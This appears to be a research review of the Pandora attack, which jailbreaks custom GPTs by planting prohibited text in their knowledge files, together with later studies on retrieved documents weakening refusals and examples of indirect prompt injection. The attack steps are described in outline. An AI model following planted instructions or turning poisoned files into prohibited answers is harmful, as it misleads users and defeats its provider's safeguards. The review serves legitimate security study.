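# Pandora: jailbreaking custom GPTs through poisoned documents

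## Custom GPTs, retrieval and two kinds of attack

Pandora is a method for getting prohibited answers out of a custom GPT, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT that a user configures with instructions and uploaded files. The attacker fills those files with prohibited material. Deng, Liu and colleagues published the method in February 2024 at a workshop of NDSS, a computer security conference. Their paper, *PANDORA*, reports that the attack succeeded in 64.3% of attempts with GPT-3.5 and 34.8% with the stronger GPT-4.

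### Custom GPTs and their builders

OpenAI launched custom GPTs on 6 November 2023. In *Introducing GPTs* (2023), it described them as assistants that anyone could make and share for a particular job, such as explaining the rules of a board game or helping to teach children maths. By January 2024, OpenAI counted about three million of them. A custom GPT's builder is the person who writes its instructions and uploads its files. Builders do not need to program, because they can fill in a form or have ChatGPT draft the settings from a description in ordinary language.

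Building a custom GPT does not retrain the model. The software developer Simon Willison made much the same observation in *Exploring GPTs* (2023), a week after the launch. His first impression was that a custom GPT was "ChatGPT in a trench coat", meaning standard GPT-4 with some ready-written prompts, though further use suggested that the combination of features could add up to more. The first impression is the important one for an attacker, because the model keeps whatever safety training it already had. The builder controls only what the model reads and which tools it can use.

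Most of that text comes from two fields in the editor. The instructions describe how the assistant should behave in every conversation. The knowledge files are documents the assistant can consult, with a limit of 20 files of up to 512 megabytes each. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* advises builders to put rules, tone and workflow in the instructions and to keep the files for reference material. A dishonest builder can ignore this advice, because a file can contain any text, including sentences that read like rules.

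Builders could share a custom GPT with chosen people, share it by link or publish it in OpenAI's GPT Store. A user who opens one sees a description and perhaps a few sample questions, and the builder cannot read the conversation that follows, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. Once somebody has built a jailbroken GPT, other people can use it without knowing how to attack a model themselves, which Deng and colleagues list among their contributions.

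In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire custom GPTs in favour of plugins, which bundle reusable instructions, reference files and connections to other services. The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, which was unchanged in OpenAI's help centre on 4 December, according to *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications teams by Comms With AI. Personal accounts can no longer create new custom GPTs, and the affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability on 26 October. Customers with an approved deferral have longer, as do workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. In September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* gave 11 February 2027 as the date for deferrals, but by December the help centre gave 28 February, according to Comms With AI.

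Knowledge files carry over to a plugin if the builder migrates the GPT and the account allows it. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says builders may be able to move a GPT's published instructions and knowledge into a plugin. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026), the migration turns the instructions into a "skill", a set of directions for a repeatable task, and copies the knowledge files into the plugin's reference files. The choice of model and existing conversations do not transfer, although Komando's *How to save your ChatGPT custom GPTs and Gemini Gems* (2026) notes that old chats stay in the user's history.

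A migrated plugin is private at first, and according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement. The retirement will therefore cut off the users of any Pandora-style GPT still in circulation, at least until its builder shares a new version. Pandora relied on one person supplying instructions and reference files that a model reads while answering someone else, and that will still be possible. Even without the retirement, nobody could now repeat the original experiment in ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdraws a model, it switches the affected GPTs to a similar current one, and by February 2026 it had removed even GPT-4o, a successor to the GPT-4 used in the Pandora tests.

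### How the files reach the model

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a builder's files may be many times longer than that limit. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds the passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. For example, if a bicycle shop uploads a 600-page workshop manual to a custom GPT and a customer asks how tight the seat-post bolt should be, the software looks for the passages about that bolt and gives the model those instead of the whole manual.

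1. **Split the files.** Software cuts the manual into passages of perhaps a few paragraphs each, which engineers call chunks. One chunk describes the clamp that holds the saddle in place.
2. **Turn text into vectors.** An embedding model, separate from the one that writes the answer, converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The customer's question goes through the same conversion.
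3. **Select the closest passages.** The system compares the question's vector with the vector of every chunk and keeps the best few, say the top three.
4. **Hand them over.** The system places the chosen chunks in the model's input together with the question, and the model writes its answer with the manual's figure for the bolt in front of it.

The comparison in step 3 needs a measure of similarity. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question *q* and a passage *p*,

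cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|).

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In this example, the question is (0.8, 0.6), the passage on the saddle clamp is (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on tyre pressure is (0.96, −0.28). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The clamp passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the tyre passage scores 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60, so the clamp passage ranks higher.

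OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* calls this semantic search. Unlike word matching, it can match a question about a "seat" to a passage that mentions only a "saddle". Exact words still help with part numbers and names, and OpenAI's file search for developers combines the two methods, as OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* explains.

After the fourth step, the model's input looks like this:

**input = instructions + retrieved passages + question**

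The model's input includes the builder's instructions, passages from the builder's files, and the user's question. OpenAI adds some standing text, and later turns also include the earlier conversation. Custom GPTs do not use memories of previous chats, so in a new conversation most of the input comes from the builder.

All three parts arrive as text. Markers can label where each part begins and who supplied it, and developers can train a model to give some parts more weight than others. But the model processes the whole input as one sequence, with no strict separation between instructions and reference material. If the bicycle manual contained the sentence "Always recommend replacing the whole wheel", the model would have to infer from context whether that was information from the manual or an instruction to follow. A retrieved passage of prohibited material would likewise be in the same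 input as the question that prompted its retrieval.

ChatGPT's handling of files is more complicated than the four steps, and outsiders know only part of how it works. Deng and colleagues describe an extra first stage, in which the GPT determines whether a question needs a lookup and, if so, picks one uploaded document to search. It then compares passages. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Understanding the Algorithm Behind ChatGPT's Custom GPTs and Improving RAG Accuracy* gives a somewhat different account, in which the model has a search tool and writes its own query for it. The reply also notes that OpenAI does not disclose the format of the results or where they go in the input.

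OpenAI has since published more detail for its business product in *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. According to that document, the system puts as much file text as it can directly into the input, up to 110,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read), and also stores the text in a search index. OpenAI equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 200 pages, so the limit is about 170 pages. A 40-page owner's booklet would go in whole. Only the opening portion of the 600-page workshop manual would go in directly, and the model would have to search for the rest. If several files together exceed the limit, the system divides half of the limit evenly among them. It then divides the other half among the files not yet fully included, in proportion to how much text each has left.

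These figures describe Enterprise accounts on a later system than the one Pandora attacked, but they are relevant to the phrase "retrieval-augmented" in the paper's title. If the Pandora GPTs received short files whole, vector search contributed little, and what mattered was that the builder's text was in the input. The attack does not depend on vector search, since in either case prohibited text reaches the model by a route other than the user's question. Deng and colleagues argue that this route was less protected because safety filters screened prompts for jailbreaks, but nothing similar covered material that came in through RAG.

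### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its safety training or its provider's rules forbid. The attacker is the person asking, or someone helping that person, and the goal is to get the forbidden answer. Deng and colleagues describe users who manipulate a system into responses that "bypass the model's ethical or operational guidelines". The attack goes against the provider's wishes, and anyone the answer later harms is usually outside the conversation.

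Before Pandora, most jailbreak research focused on the wording of the prompt, which is also where providers had concentrated their filters. People wrote jailbreak prompts by hand, had language models generate them, or used search algorithms to find strings of characters that made a refusal less likely when added to a question.

The victim of prompt injection is a party to the conversation. The attacker gets their own instructions into the input of a system that is supposed to work for someone else, and turns it against its user or operator. Sometimes the attacker types the instructions directly. For example, a visitor to the bicycle shop's assistant might persuade it to ignore the shop's price list and promise a discount at the shop's expense.

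In an indirect prompt injection, a term that Greshake and colleagues introduced in 2023, an attacker plants instructions in material that someone else's AI system later reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The attacker never interacts with the system directly. For example, a cyclist asks an assistant with web search to compare brake pads, and one manufacturer has hidden a line on its product page telling AI systems to rank its pads first. The assistant follows that line, so the cyclist gets bad advice in response to an ordinary question.

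Chatbots are allowed to recommend brake pads, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not protect the cyclist. The harm comes from whose instructions the model followed. In a jailbreak, by contrast, it hardly matters who asks, because the provider does not want the model to give anyone the answer.

Deng and colleagues call their technique RAG poisoning, which means putting harmful or false text into the documents a system retrieves from in order to change its answers. It can be used for either kind of attack. An outsider who slips a false page into the bicycle shop's manual poisons the shop's retrieval and harms its customers. A builder can also poison the files of their own custom GPT because they want the answers that result.

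In Pandora, the person who builds the custom GPT writes its instructions and plants the poisoned documents, and the people who question it also want the prohibited answers. The Pandora paper calls this an "indirect" jailbreak because the forbidden content comes through the files rather than the question. The paper also treats prompt injection as a general technique that jailbreaks use, so by its terminology Pandora could count as a kind of indirect prompt injection. Judged by who attacks whom, however, it is a jailbreak, because builder and user both want the model to give answers that OpenAI's rules prohibit.

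## How Pandora was built and what it scored

Deng and colleagues prepared a Pandora GPT in three stages. They collected prohibited text, packaged it as files, and told the GPT how to use them.

In the first stage, the researchers chose a kind of content that OpenAI's rules forbid and gathered material on it from high-ranking web search results and a freely available language model with weak safeguards. They then edited the text to make filters less likely to catch it and ChatGPT less likely to refuse. In the second stage, they turned the text into knowledge files that resembled genuine reference documents. Each file covered one topic because they had observed that a custom GPT usually consulted one file at a time, and they wanted a question to lead to the matching file.

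The third stage was the builder's instructions, which directed the GPT to check its files before answering every question, then to reword and extend what it found. The instructions also contained short extracts from the collected text to steer the answers, so some of the prohibited material reached the model without retrieval.

### Why the authors expected it to work

Deng and colleagues give two reasons why poisoned documents could jailbreak a custom GPT. First, language models are trained to predict how a text continues, so they tend to produce writing that fits whatever is already in their input. If the input contains several paragraphs of prohibited material, another paragraph of the same kind is a natural continuation. Second, providers' filters screened prompts but not retrieved files.

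The point about continuation is plausible but incomplete, because safety training also changes how a model continues a text, and a refusal is one possible continuation. The point about filters fits the method less well. If nothing screened the files, the authors didn't need to edit the text or package it with filters in mind. They say that their approach got past OpenAI's detection in practice, but they report no trial with unedited files, so it is unclear whether the precautions mattered.

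The authors had no access to ChatGPT's internals. They based their account of how a custom GPT chooses and reads a file on their own tests, and they cite no OpenAI document for it. They acknowledge that the attack "largely operates in a black-box nature" and leave the causes of its successes to future work.

### The experiment

The team built four custom GPTs, one each for adult content, harmful and abusive content, privacy violations, and illegal content. They wrote ten questions for each GPT and asked them first with GPT-3.5 as the underlying model, then with GPT-4. For comparison, they asked ordinary ChatGPT the same questions.

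The researchers judged the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it was relevant to the question and gave comprehensive, detailed instructions or explanations. Failures therefore included vague and off-topic answers as well as refusals, and the paper does not report how many there were of each. It also does not report how many people judged each answer, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which system had produced it. These missing details about the judging matter little for the difference between 3% and 64%, but more for smaller differences, such as those between categories.

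Deng and colleagues reported these success rates:

| Category | Plain question to ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 | Plain question to ChatGPT, GPT-4 | Pandora custom GPT, GPT-3.5 | Pandora custom GPT, GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.0% | 0.0% | 58.0% | 19.0% | 19.3% |
| Harmful | 2.0% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 23.0% | 21.8% |
| Privacy | 6.0% | 1.0% | 78.0% | 56.0% | 35.3% |
| Illegal | 3.0% | 3.0% | 59.0% | 41.0% | 26.5% |
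| Average | 3.0% | 1.0% | 64.3% | 34.8% | 25.7% |

The printed average for adult content is slightly wrong. The four figures beside it add up to 78, so the average should be 19.5%. The last column is of limited use anyway, because it averages the results of attacks together with those of plain questions.

Pandora's higher success rate, 64.3%, was measured on GPT-3.5. Builders could test a GPT on that model during development, but released GPTs ran only on GPT-4 and only for paying subscribers, so the rate for a jailbroken GPT that other people could use is 34.8%. The team also used GPT-3.5 while designing and adjusting the GPTs. If they revised the instructions until GPT-3.5 complied and then measured success on the same model, the 64.3% figure would be somewhat inflated.

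With GPT-4, the success rate fell by 39 percentage points for both adult and harmful content, but by 22 for privacy and 18 for illegal content. The authors attribute GPT-4's greater resistance to better alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developer intends. If they are right, this training still had an effect when the prohibited text came from a file.

The paper is inconsistent about how often the team asked each question. One passage describes five rounds, while another gives ten iterations per question, or 100 tests per category. The table supports the second account. Five repeats of ten questions would make 50 tests, which could produce only even percentages, but the table includes 19, 23, 41 and 59. Five rounds with two attempts at each question would fit both descriptions, but the paper does not mention this procedure.

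The test was small partly because OpenAI limited users to 40 queries to custom GPTs every three hours. The 400 GPT-4 attempts needed ten of these allowances, which takes at least 27 hours on a single account. The authors call the evaluation preliminary and the paper a work in progress. They also had little time, because the NDSS workshop's submission deadline was 13 January 2024, less than ten weeks after OpenAI launched custom GPTs. They say they responsibly reported their findings, but they don't name the recipient or describe any response.

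The workshop covered AI and confidential computing (hardware that protects data while a program is using it). Pandora won the workshop's Distinguished Paper Award, according to Nanyang Technological University's *SCSE Team wins Distinguished Paper Award* (2024). The event was small, with twelve papers listed at eight minutes each in AISCC's *Workshop Schedule*.

### What the baseline leaves out

The baseline, against which Pandora's success rate is compared, was asking ChatGPT prohibited questions without disguise or persuasion. A model with any safety training should refuse most such questions, and GPT-4 gave a successful answer to only 4 of 400. The comparison shows that the Pandora GPTs answered prohibited questions more often than plain ChatGPT did. It does not show that poisoning files works better than other jailbreaks.

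In the introduction, Deng and colleagues write that Pandora surpasses "the effectiveness of direct jailbreak attacks", but the table contains no such attack. The paper cites several automated methods for writing jailbreak prompts, including Masterkey, which the same six researchers had developed with three others in 2023. Testing one of these methods on the forty questions would have given a fair comparison.

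The misreading also appears in Promptfoo's *RAG Poisoning Jailbreak*, an entry in an online catalogue of language model weaknesses. The entry describes Pandora's success rates as higher than those of "direct prompt injection attacks", which the experiment did not include either. It lists no independent reproduction of the results.

A second gap is that the experiment doesn't show what caused the successes. Unlike the model asked the plain question, the Pandora GPT received a builder's instructions, which included extracts of prohibited text, and could consult files containing more. Any of these differences might account for most of the successes. Instructions alone can jailbreak a model, as handwritten jailbreak prompts had done since ChatGPT appeared. No condition in the experiment separates retrieval from the other differences, although the paper's title attributes the jailbreaks to it.

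The team could have tested the instructions alone by keeping them, removing the extracts and replacing the files with harmless ones, such as the bicycle manual. If the GPT had still answered 30% of the prohibited questions, the files would have contributed little. The reverse test would keep the poisoned files and use neutral instructions, such as a request to answer politely. A high success rate there would be good evidence that retrieved text weakens refusals by itself. Later tests, including the RAG-Safety-Bench benchmark, examined this effect.

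The claim about filters needs a different control. An experimenter could paste the contents of a poisoned file into the user's message, the route that providers were supposedly monitoring. If the success rate dropped sharply, the route would matter. If it stayed the same, the paper's explanation about filters would be much weaker, and the effect would come from the text itself or the instructions.

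The query cap is a reasonable excuse for leaving out some controls on GPT-4, since each extra condition would have taken another 400 queries and more than a day. It is a weaker excuse for GPT-3.5, where the controls could have been run first, because a footnote in the paper says builders could test that model indefinitely.

### How precise the figures are

Deng and colleagues give no margins of error. The published percentages allow a rough calculation, which is not in the paper. On GPT-4, the four categories had 19, 23, 56 and 41 successes in 100 attempts each, or 139 in 400. If *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of independent attempts, the usual 95% margin is

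**margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).**

With *p* = 0.3475 and *n* = 400, the margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, so on that assumption the true rate lies between about 30% and 39%.

The 400 attempts were forty questions asked ten times each. A question that works once is more likely to work again, so repeating it adds less information than asking a new one. If all ten repeats of a question always gave the same result, the experiment would contain only forty independent observations. The margin of error would then be 14.8 points, giving a range of about 20% to 50%.

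The truth is somewhere between the two cases. Statisticians describe the similarity of repeats with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they always agree. With ten repeats per question, the effective number of attempts is

***n*(effective) = 400 / (1 + 9ρ).**

A correlation of 0.5 gives about 73 effective attempts and a margin of about 11 points. Attempts at the same question can't have agreed perfectly, because ten questions that each always succeeded or always failed would produce only multiples of 10%, and none of the four GPT-4 figures is one. They could have nearly agreed. For example, the 23% for harmful content could come from two questions that always worked, a third that worked three times in ten, and seven that never worked. Outsiders can't narrow the range further without results for each question.

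Even at the low end of the widest margin, Pandora's success rate is 20%, still far above the 1% for plain questions. The 29.5-point gap between the two models is also larger than its margin, which is about 21 points if repeats always give the same result.

The ranking of the categories is much less certain. Deng and colleagues call privacy "consistently the easiest to jailbreak", and it has the highest success rate in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, plain questions to GPT-4, privacy had one success and illegal content had three. That difference is too small to mean anything, but it still makes "consistently" wrong. Among the Pandora GPTs on GPT-4, privacy leads illegal content by 15 points. The margin of error on that lead is about 14 points if all attempts are independent and about 43 if repeated attempts at the same question always give the same result, so the order could easily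 change with ten other questions per category.

These margins don't account for the choice of files and instructions. The team reported one GPT per category, and a GPT built with different files or instructions might have scored well outside the range.

### What a successful answer adds

The builder of a Pandora GPT already has the prohibited text before the GPT produces anything, and much of that text came from the first results of a web search. This raises the question of how much harm the GPT's answers add.

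The manual that the bicycle shop uploaded gives the correct tightness for the seat-post bolt. If the assistant repeats that figure, it saves the customer some reading but adds nothing to the manual. If it also explains how to free a bolt that has rusted in place, which the manual doesn't cover, that explanation comes from the model's own training.

Pandora's instructions asked the GPT to reword the files and then extend them. The judging criteria did not separate the two, so a relevant, detailed answer could count as a success whether it closely followed the file or filled serious gaps in it. The 34.8% figure therefore doesn't show how many successes were of each kind. The published criteria also include neither accuracy nor novelty. A stricter test would have compared each answer with its source file and asked expert judges whether the additions were correct and useful.

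How much this matters depends on the category. For instructions on committing a crime, the main worry is that the model gives someone a new ability, so paraphrasing a public web page is a minor failure compared with correctly improving on it, which is serious. For abusive or adult material, the novelty of the information hardly matters, because the rules restrict producing more of the material at all. In the privacy category, a GPT that repeats a personal detail from the builder's file exposes it to new readers, but that is not evidence that the model leaks personal data from its training.

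Sharing the GPT also changes the answer, because a stranger who opens it may never have seen the file or known how to find or understand its contents. Even a faithful summary is new to that person. The builder could have sent them the file instead, so the GPT's contribution is convenience. It finds the relevant part, puts it in plain language and answers further questions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models behave, bars them from generating "restricted content", which includes sensitive personal data and detailed instructions for dangerous activities. It makes an exception for some cases in which the model transforms restricted text that the user provided, so the source of the text matters. A builder who asks their own GPT to reword an uploaded file comes fairly close to that exception, but a stranger who questions the same GPT does not, because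 they provided only a question. Adding dangerous detail to the file goes beyond transforming it, whoever asks.

A builder's instructions cannot give permission either. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a library assistant that it can output any book in full, but the assistant should still decline a request for a protected book and offer a summary. OpenAI first released these rules in May 2024, three months after the workshop, so the researchers were not applying them. Under the 2025 version, a reworded file could be acceptable when its owner asks for it and a violation when a stranger does, but Pandora's scoring would count both as successes.

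## Later tests of whether retrieved documents weaken refusals

Pandora relied on the assumption that a model is more likely to give a forbidden answer when a document supplies it, but its experiment did not isolate the documents' effect. Researchers have since tested this assumption with better controls, mostly using ordinary, unpoisoned text.

### Harmful questions with Wikipedia passages

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered first from its own knowledge, then from only the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a word-matching search ranked highest for the question, and finally from both. The classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

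Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe when given documents. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well made almost no difference.

The obvious suspicion is that Wikipedia contained the harmful answers. To check, the researchers had two models look for harmful answers in the retrieved paragraphs, and they counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, most of them about malware. These are the rates of unsafe answers for three of the models:

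| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents had the larger effect, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is

**0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%,**

so about four fifths of its unsafe answers followed documents that both judges had passed as safe.

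The last column covers only questions for which the search retrieved unsafe documents, and the models may have been readier to answer those questions anyway. For GPT-4o, the rise from 3.6% to 11.4% is firmer evidence than the rise from 11.4% to 38.3%, because the first two figures cover nearly the same questions.

Gemma-7B seemed to be an exception, with 3.4% unsafe answers without documents and 2.2% with safe ones. However, it was also bad at using documents. When the researchers gave it harmless questions along with passages containing the answers, it refused 22% of the questions and answered only 42.5% correctly. Some of its apparent safety therefore came from failing to find an answer.

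Newer models have superseded all eleven. The percentages are evidence that retrieval can weaken refusals, but they don't indicate how often a current chatbot would comply with harmful requests.

### Separating the answer from the topic

A cleaner test keeps the question the same and changes the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) did this in *RAG-Safety-Bench* with 346 harmful questions covering 20 kinds of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles that contained the answers. The researchers supplied the documents directly, so the quality of a search engine did not affect the results.

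Each question appeared in four conditions. Suppose the question is how to defeat a particular bicycle lock. In the first condition, the model gets no documents. In the second, it gets an article that describes the method. In the third, it gets articles on the same topic, such as other locks or bicycle theft, that don't contain the answer. In the fourth, it gets random harmless articles, for example on birds or arboretums.

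The five open models gave correct answers at these rates:

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An answer counted as correct if it conveyed at least one of the specific facts or methods in a reference answer. Part of the rise in the second column therefore comes from the documents supplying facts the model lacked. This effect can be large. On a separate benchmark of harmless questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 4.5% correct without documents to 87.8% with the right one. It scored less than half that, 41.3%, on the harmful questions, which suggests that it still often refused or held back information. Ministral-3-8B,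 by contrast, scored 84.4% on the harmless questions and 90.7% on the harmful ones. These comparisons are rough because the two benchmarks differ in their questions and scoring.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured harmfulness separately, counting an answer as harmful when at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. All five models gave harmful answers most often when a document contained the answer. When the documents covered the same topic but did not contain the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi's rate was slightly above its very low no-document rate, and only Qwen's was clearly higher.

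The harmfulness rates were lower than the rates of correct answers. Some correct answers included warnings that the material was for education only, and the classifiers missed others that they probably should have flagged, typically about historical events or nonviolent crimes. The classifiers often labeled individual answers differently, although their overall trends were similar.

Random documents produced the safest answers in every model, so a longer input does not by itself weaken refusals. But the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the documents, and many of the extra refusals were statements that the documents didn't contain the information. The result therefore doesn't show that random documents make a model more cautious.

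### Whether harmless documents matter

These two studies seem to disagree about whether harmless documents weaken refusals. An and colleagues found higher rates of unsafe answers with harmless documents in nine of eleven models, while RAG-Safety-Bench found a clear effect in only one of five.

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) took a third position, that the decline in refusals when a model becomes an agent is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". They compared plain models with agents that could decide to search Wikipedia or the open web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% without retrieval and between 57% and 68% as an agent without added safety prompts.

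Yu and colleagues' evidence is narrower than that phrase suggests. They tested one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and varied how many documents the agent retrieved and how accurately it searched. One document was enough to lower refusals, ten per search lowered them only slightly further, and much more accurate searching changed little. They did not compare harmful documents with harmless ones, or relevant documents with deliberately irrelevant ones. RAG-Safety-Bench tested irrelevant documents in its random condition, and the result counts against the idea that any retrieved text weakens refusals.

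A study from May 2026 helps to reconcile the findings. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages, ranging from pages that opposed the harmful act to pages that enabled it. They scored the answers of eight open models from 1, a full refusal, to 5, full compliance. The average scores were:

| Page given to the model | Average harm score |
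|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| On the topic, opposing the act | 2.25 |
| On the topic, enabling the act | 2.91 |

The topic of the retrieved pages affects this score, and harmful content adds to the effect. Even pages of warnings raised the score in seven of the eight models.

Three of the eight models also appear in RAG-Safety-Bench, and the studies largely agree on them. Opposing pages raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90 but had no reliable effect on Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the models that Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen family, compared with one in five in RAG-Safety-Bench, so part of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of models.

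The choice of questions probably explains some of the remaining difference. An and colleagues counted tailored financial advice and unauthorised legal advice as unsafe, and an encyclopedia passage could easily prompt either. RAG-Safety-Bench excluded specialised advice, and its questions required particular facts, so a model that kept to articles without those facts could say little that was harmful.

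### Why a document might change a refusal

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers the model gave when the documents were safe. In some, the model repurposed information from the documents, turning a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit, and an explanation of climate change denial into a speech promoting it. In others, it added harmful material from its own knowledge, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

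They suspect that safety training is the common cause. Developers train models to refuse harmful questions asked directly, but a request to summarise sources looks like a different task, so the training may not carry over. Yu and colleagues suggest something similar, and add that instructions to retrieve and answer may outweigh instructions to be safe.

Nawal and colleagues tested the second pattern more directly. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B pages that opposed the harmful act, and versions of those pages that kept the warnings but replaced words specific to the harmful subject. The probability that the model began its answer like a refusal was 83% with no page, 18% with the original page, 65% with the rewritten one and 77% with an unrelated page fetched in the same way. The subject matter therefore caused most of the drop, and the act of searching caused little of it.

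That test used 50 requests for which the researchers say the page had already raised the harm score, although elsewhere they count only 26 such cases for this model. Either way, the test helps explain how the effect works where it occurs, but not how common it is.

Deng and colleagues explained Pandora by a model's tendency to continue whatever kind of text is in its input. These results only partly support that explanation. It accounts for enabling pages having the largest effect, but not for pages of warnings also weakening refusals, since the natural continuation of warnings is more warnings. A better explanation for those cases is that the pages cue information the model learned in training.

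The average harm score was also higher when the model fetched the pages in response to the harmful request (2.66) than when it had fetched the same pages one turn earlier for a harmless reason (2.44). Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model that has already acted on a request becomes less likely to refuse it.

If the weakness comes from gaps in safety training, further safety training should reduce it, and *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that it did. On 313 harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 14.3% without retrieval, 51.0% when the system always added documents, and 27.3% when the model could choose whether to search. Training the model only to search well and answer factual questions raised the last figure to 36.3%. Filtering unsafe documents out of the results then lowered it only to 35.2%.

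Adding safety examples to the training and rewarding both safe searches and safe answers reduced the rate to 0.2% with no loss of accuracy on trivia questions. A smaller 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same method still gave harmful answers to 15.0% of the requests. Zhan and colleagues tested only small open models.

### Commercial models in 2026

There is less evidence on commercial models, partly because harmful test questions can break the providers' terms of service. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left such models out for this reason, but Nawal and colleagues tested some in their May study. Opposing pages raised the harm scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points on the five-point scale, but they raised the scores of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. Merely bringing up a harmful topic therefore had little effect on GPT-4, the stronger of the models that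 Pandora attacked.

The same three researchers used enabling pages in a later paper, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026). They gave each model 296 harmful requests with a link to a page that directly assisted the act. The model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then refuse. The last column here is not in the paper. It multiplies the other two to estimate how many of all the requests ended in a harmful answer after a fetch. The figures are for requests in English:

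| Model | Fetched the page | Harmful answers after fetching | Harmful answers, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 44.4% | about 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2% | 21.4% | about 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% | 73.5% | about 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 46.7% | about 22% |

All four models declined to fetch the page for more than half of the requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a harmful answer to nearly half of the requests for which it did fetch the page, so its safety depended heavily on declining to fetch. This is relevant to Pandora because its instructions told the GPT to check its files before answering every question. If the GPT obeyed, it could refuse only after retrieving the documents.

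These figures cannot show how much the pages contributed, because Nawal and colleagues did not report how the models answered the same requests without a page. Eighty of the requests were about copyrighted text, which models often reproduce from memory. None of the four models was its maker's newest when the paper appeared in October 2026.

### What applies to Pandora

Pandora lacked a control that combined harmful files with neutral instructions, and the answer-present condition in RAG-Safety-Bench is close to one. Harmful answers became more common in all five models, which is good evidence that a document containing a forbidden answer can weaken refusals even without hostile instructions from the builder. The size of the effect varied too much between models to estimate it for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

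Neither An and colleagues nor Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested custom GPTs or hostile instructions from a builder, so their results cannot show how much of Pandora's success came from its instructions rather than its poisoned documents.

The studies also did not test Pandora's claim about filters. The researchers placed documents in their own prompts or served them through their own search tools, so the text never passed through ChatGPT's file uploads or any screening OpenAI applied there.

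GPT-4o's 38.3% with unsafe documents is close to Pandora's 34.8% on GPT-4 only by coincidence. An and colleagues tested a different model with different questions, and they used a classifier to detect unsafe content, whereas Pandora's judges also required an answer to be relevant and detailed.

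## How Pandora compares with indirect prompt injection

Pandora and indirect prompt injection both work through text that a model reads while answering a question, but they differ in who supplies the text and who is harmed. Three other attacks are useful comparisons: PoisonedRAG, Poisoned LangChain and the original demonstrations of indirect prompt injection.

### Attacks by outsiders

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) set out to show that an attacker with no access to an AI system could take control of it while somebody else was using it. Their main target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. When opened in the Edge browser's sidebar, Bing Chat could read the page the user was viewing. The researchers hid instructions in web pages, opened the pages on their own computer and chatted with Bing as ordinary users would. They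 kept the pages off the public web so that nobody else's assistant would pick up the instructions.

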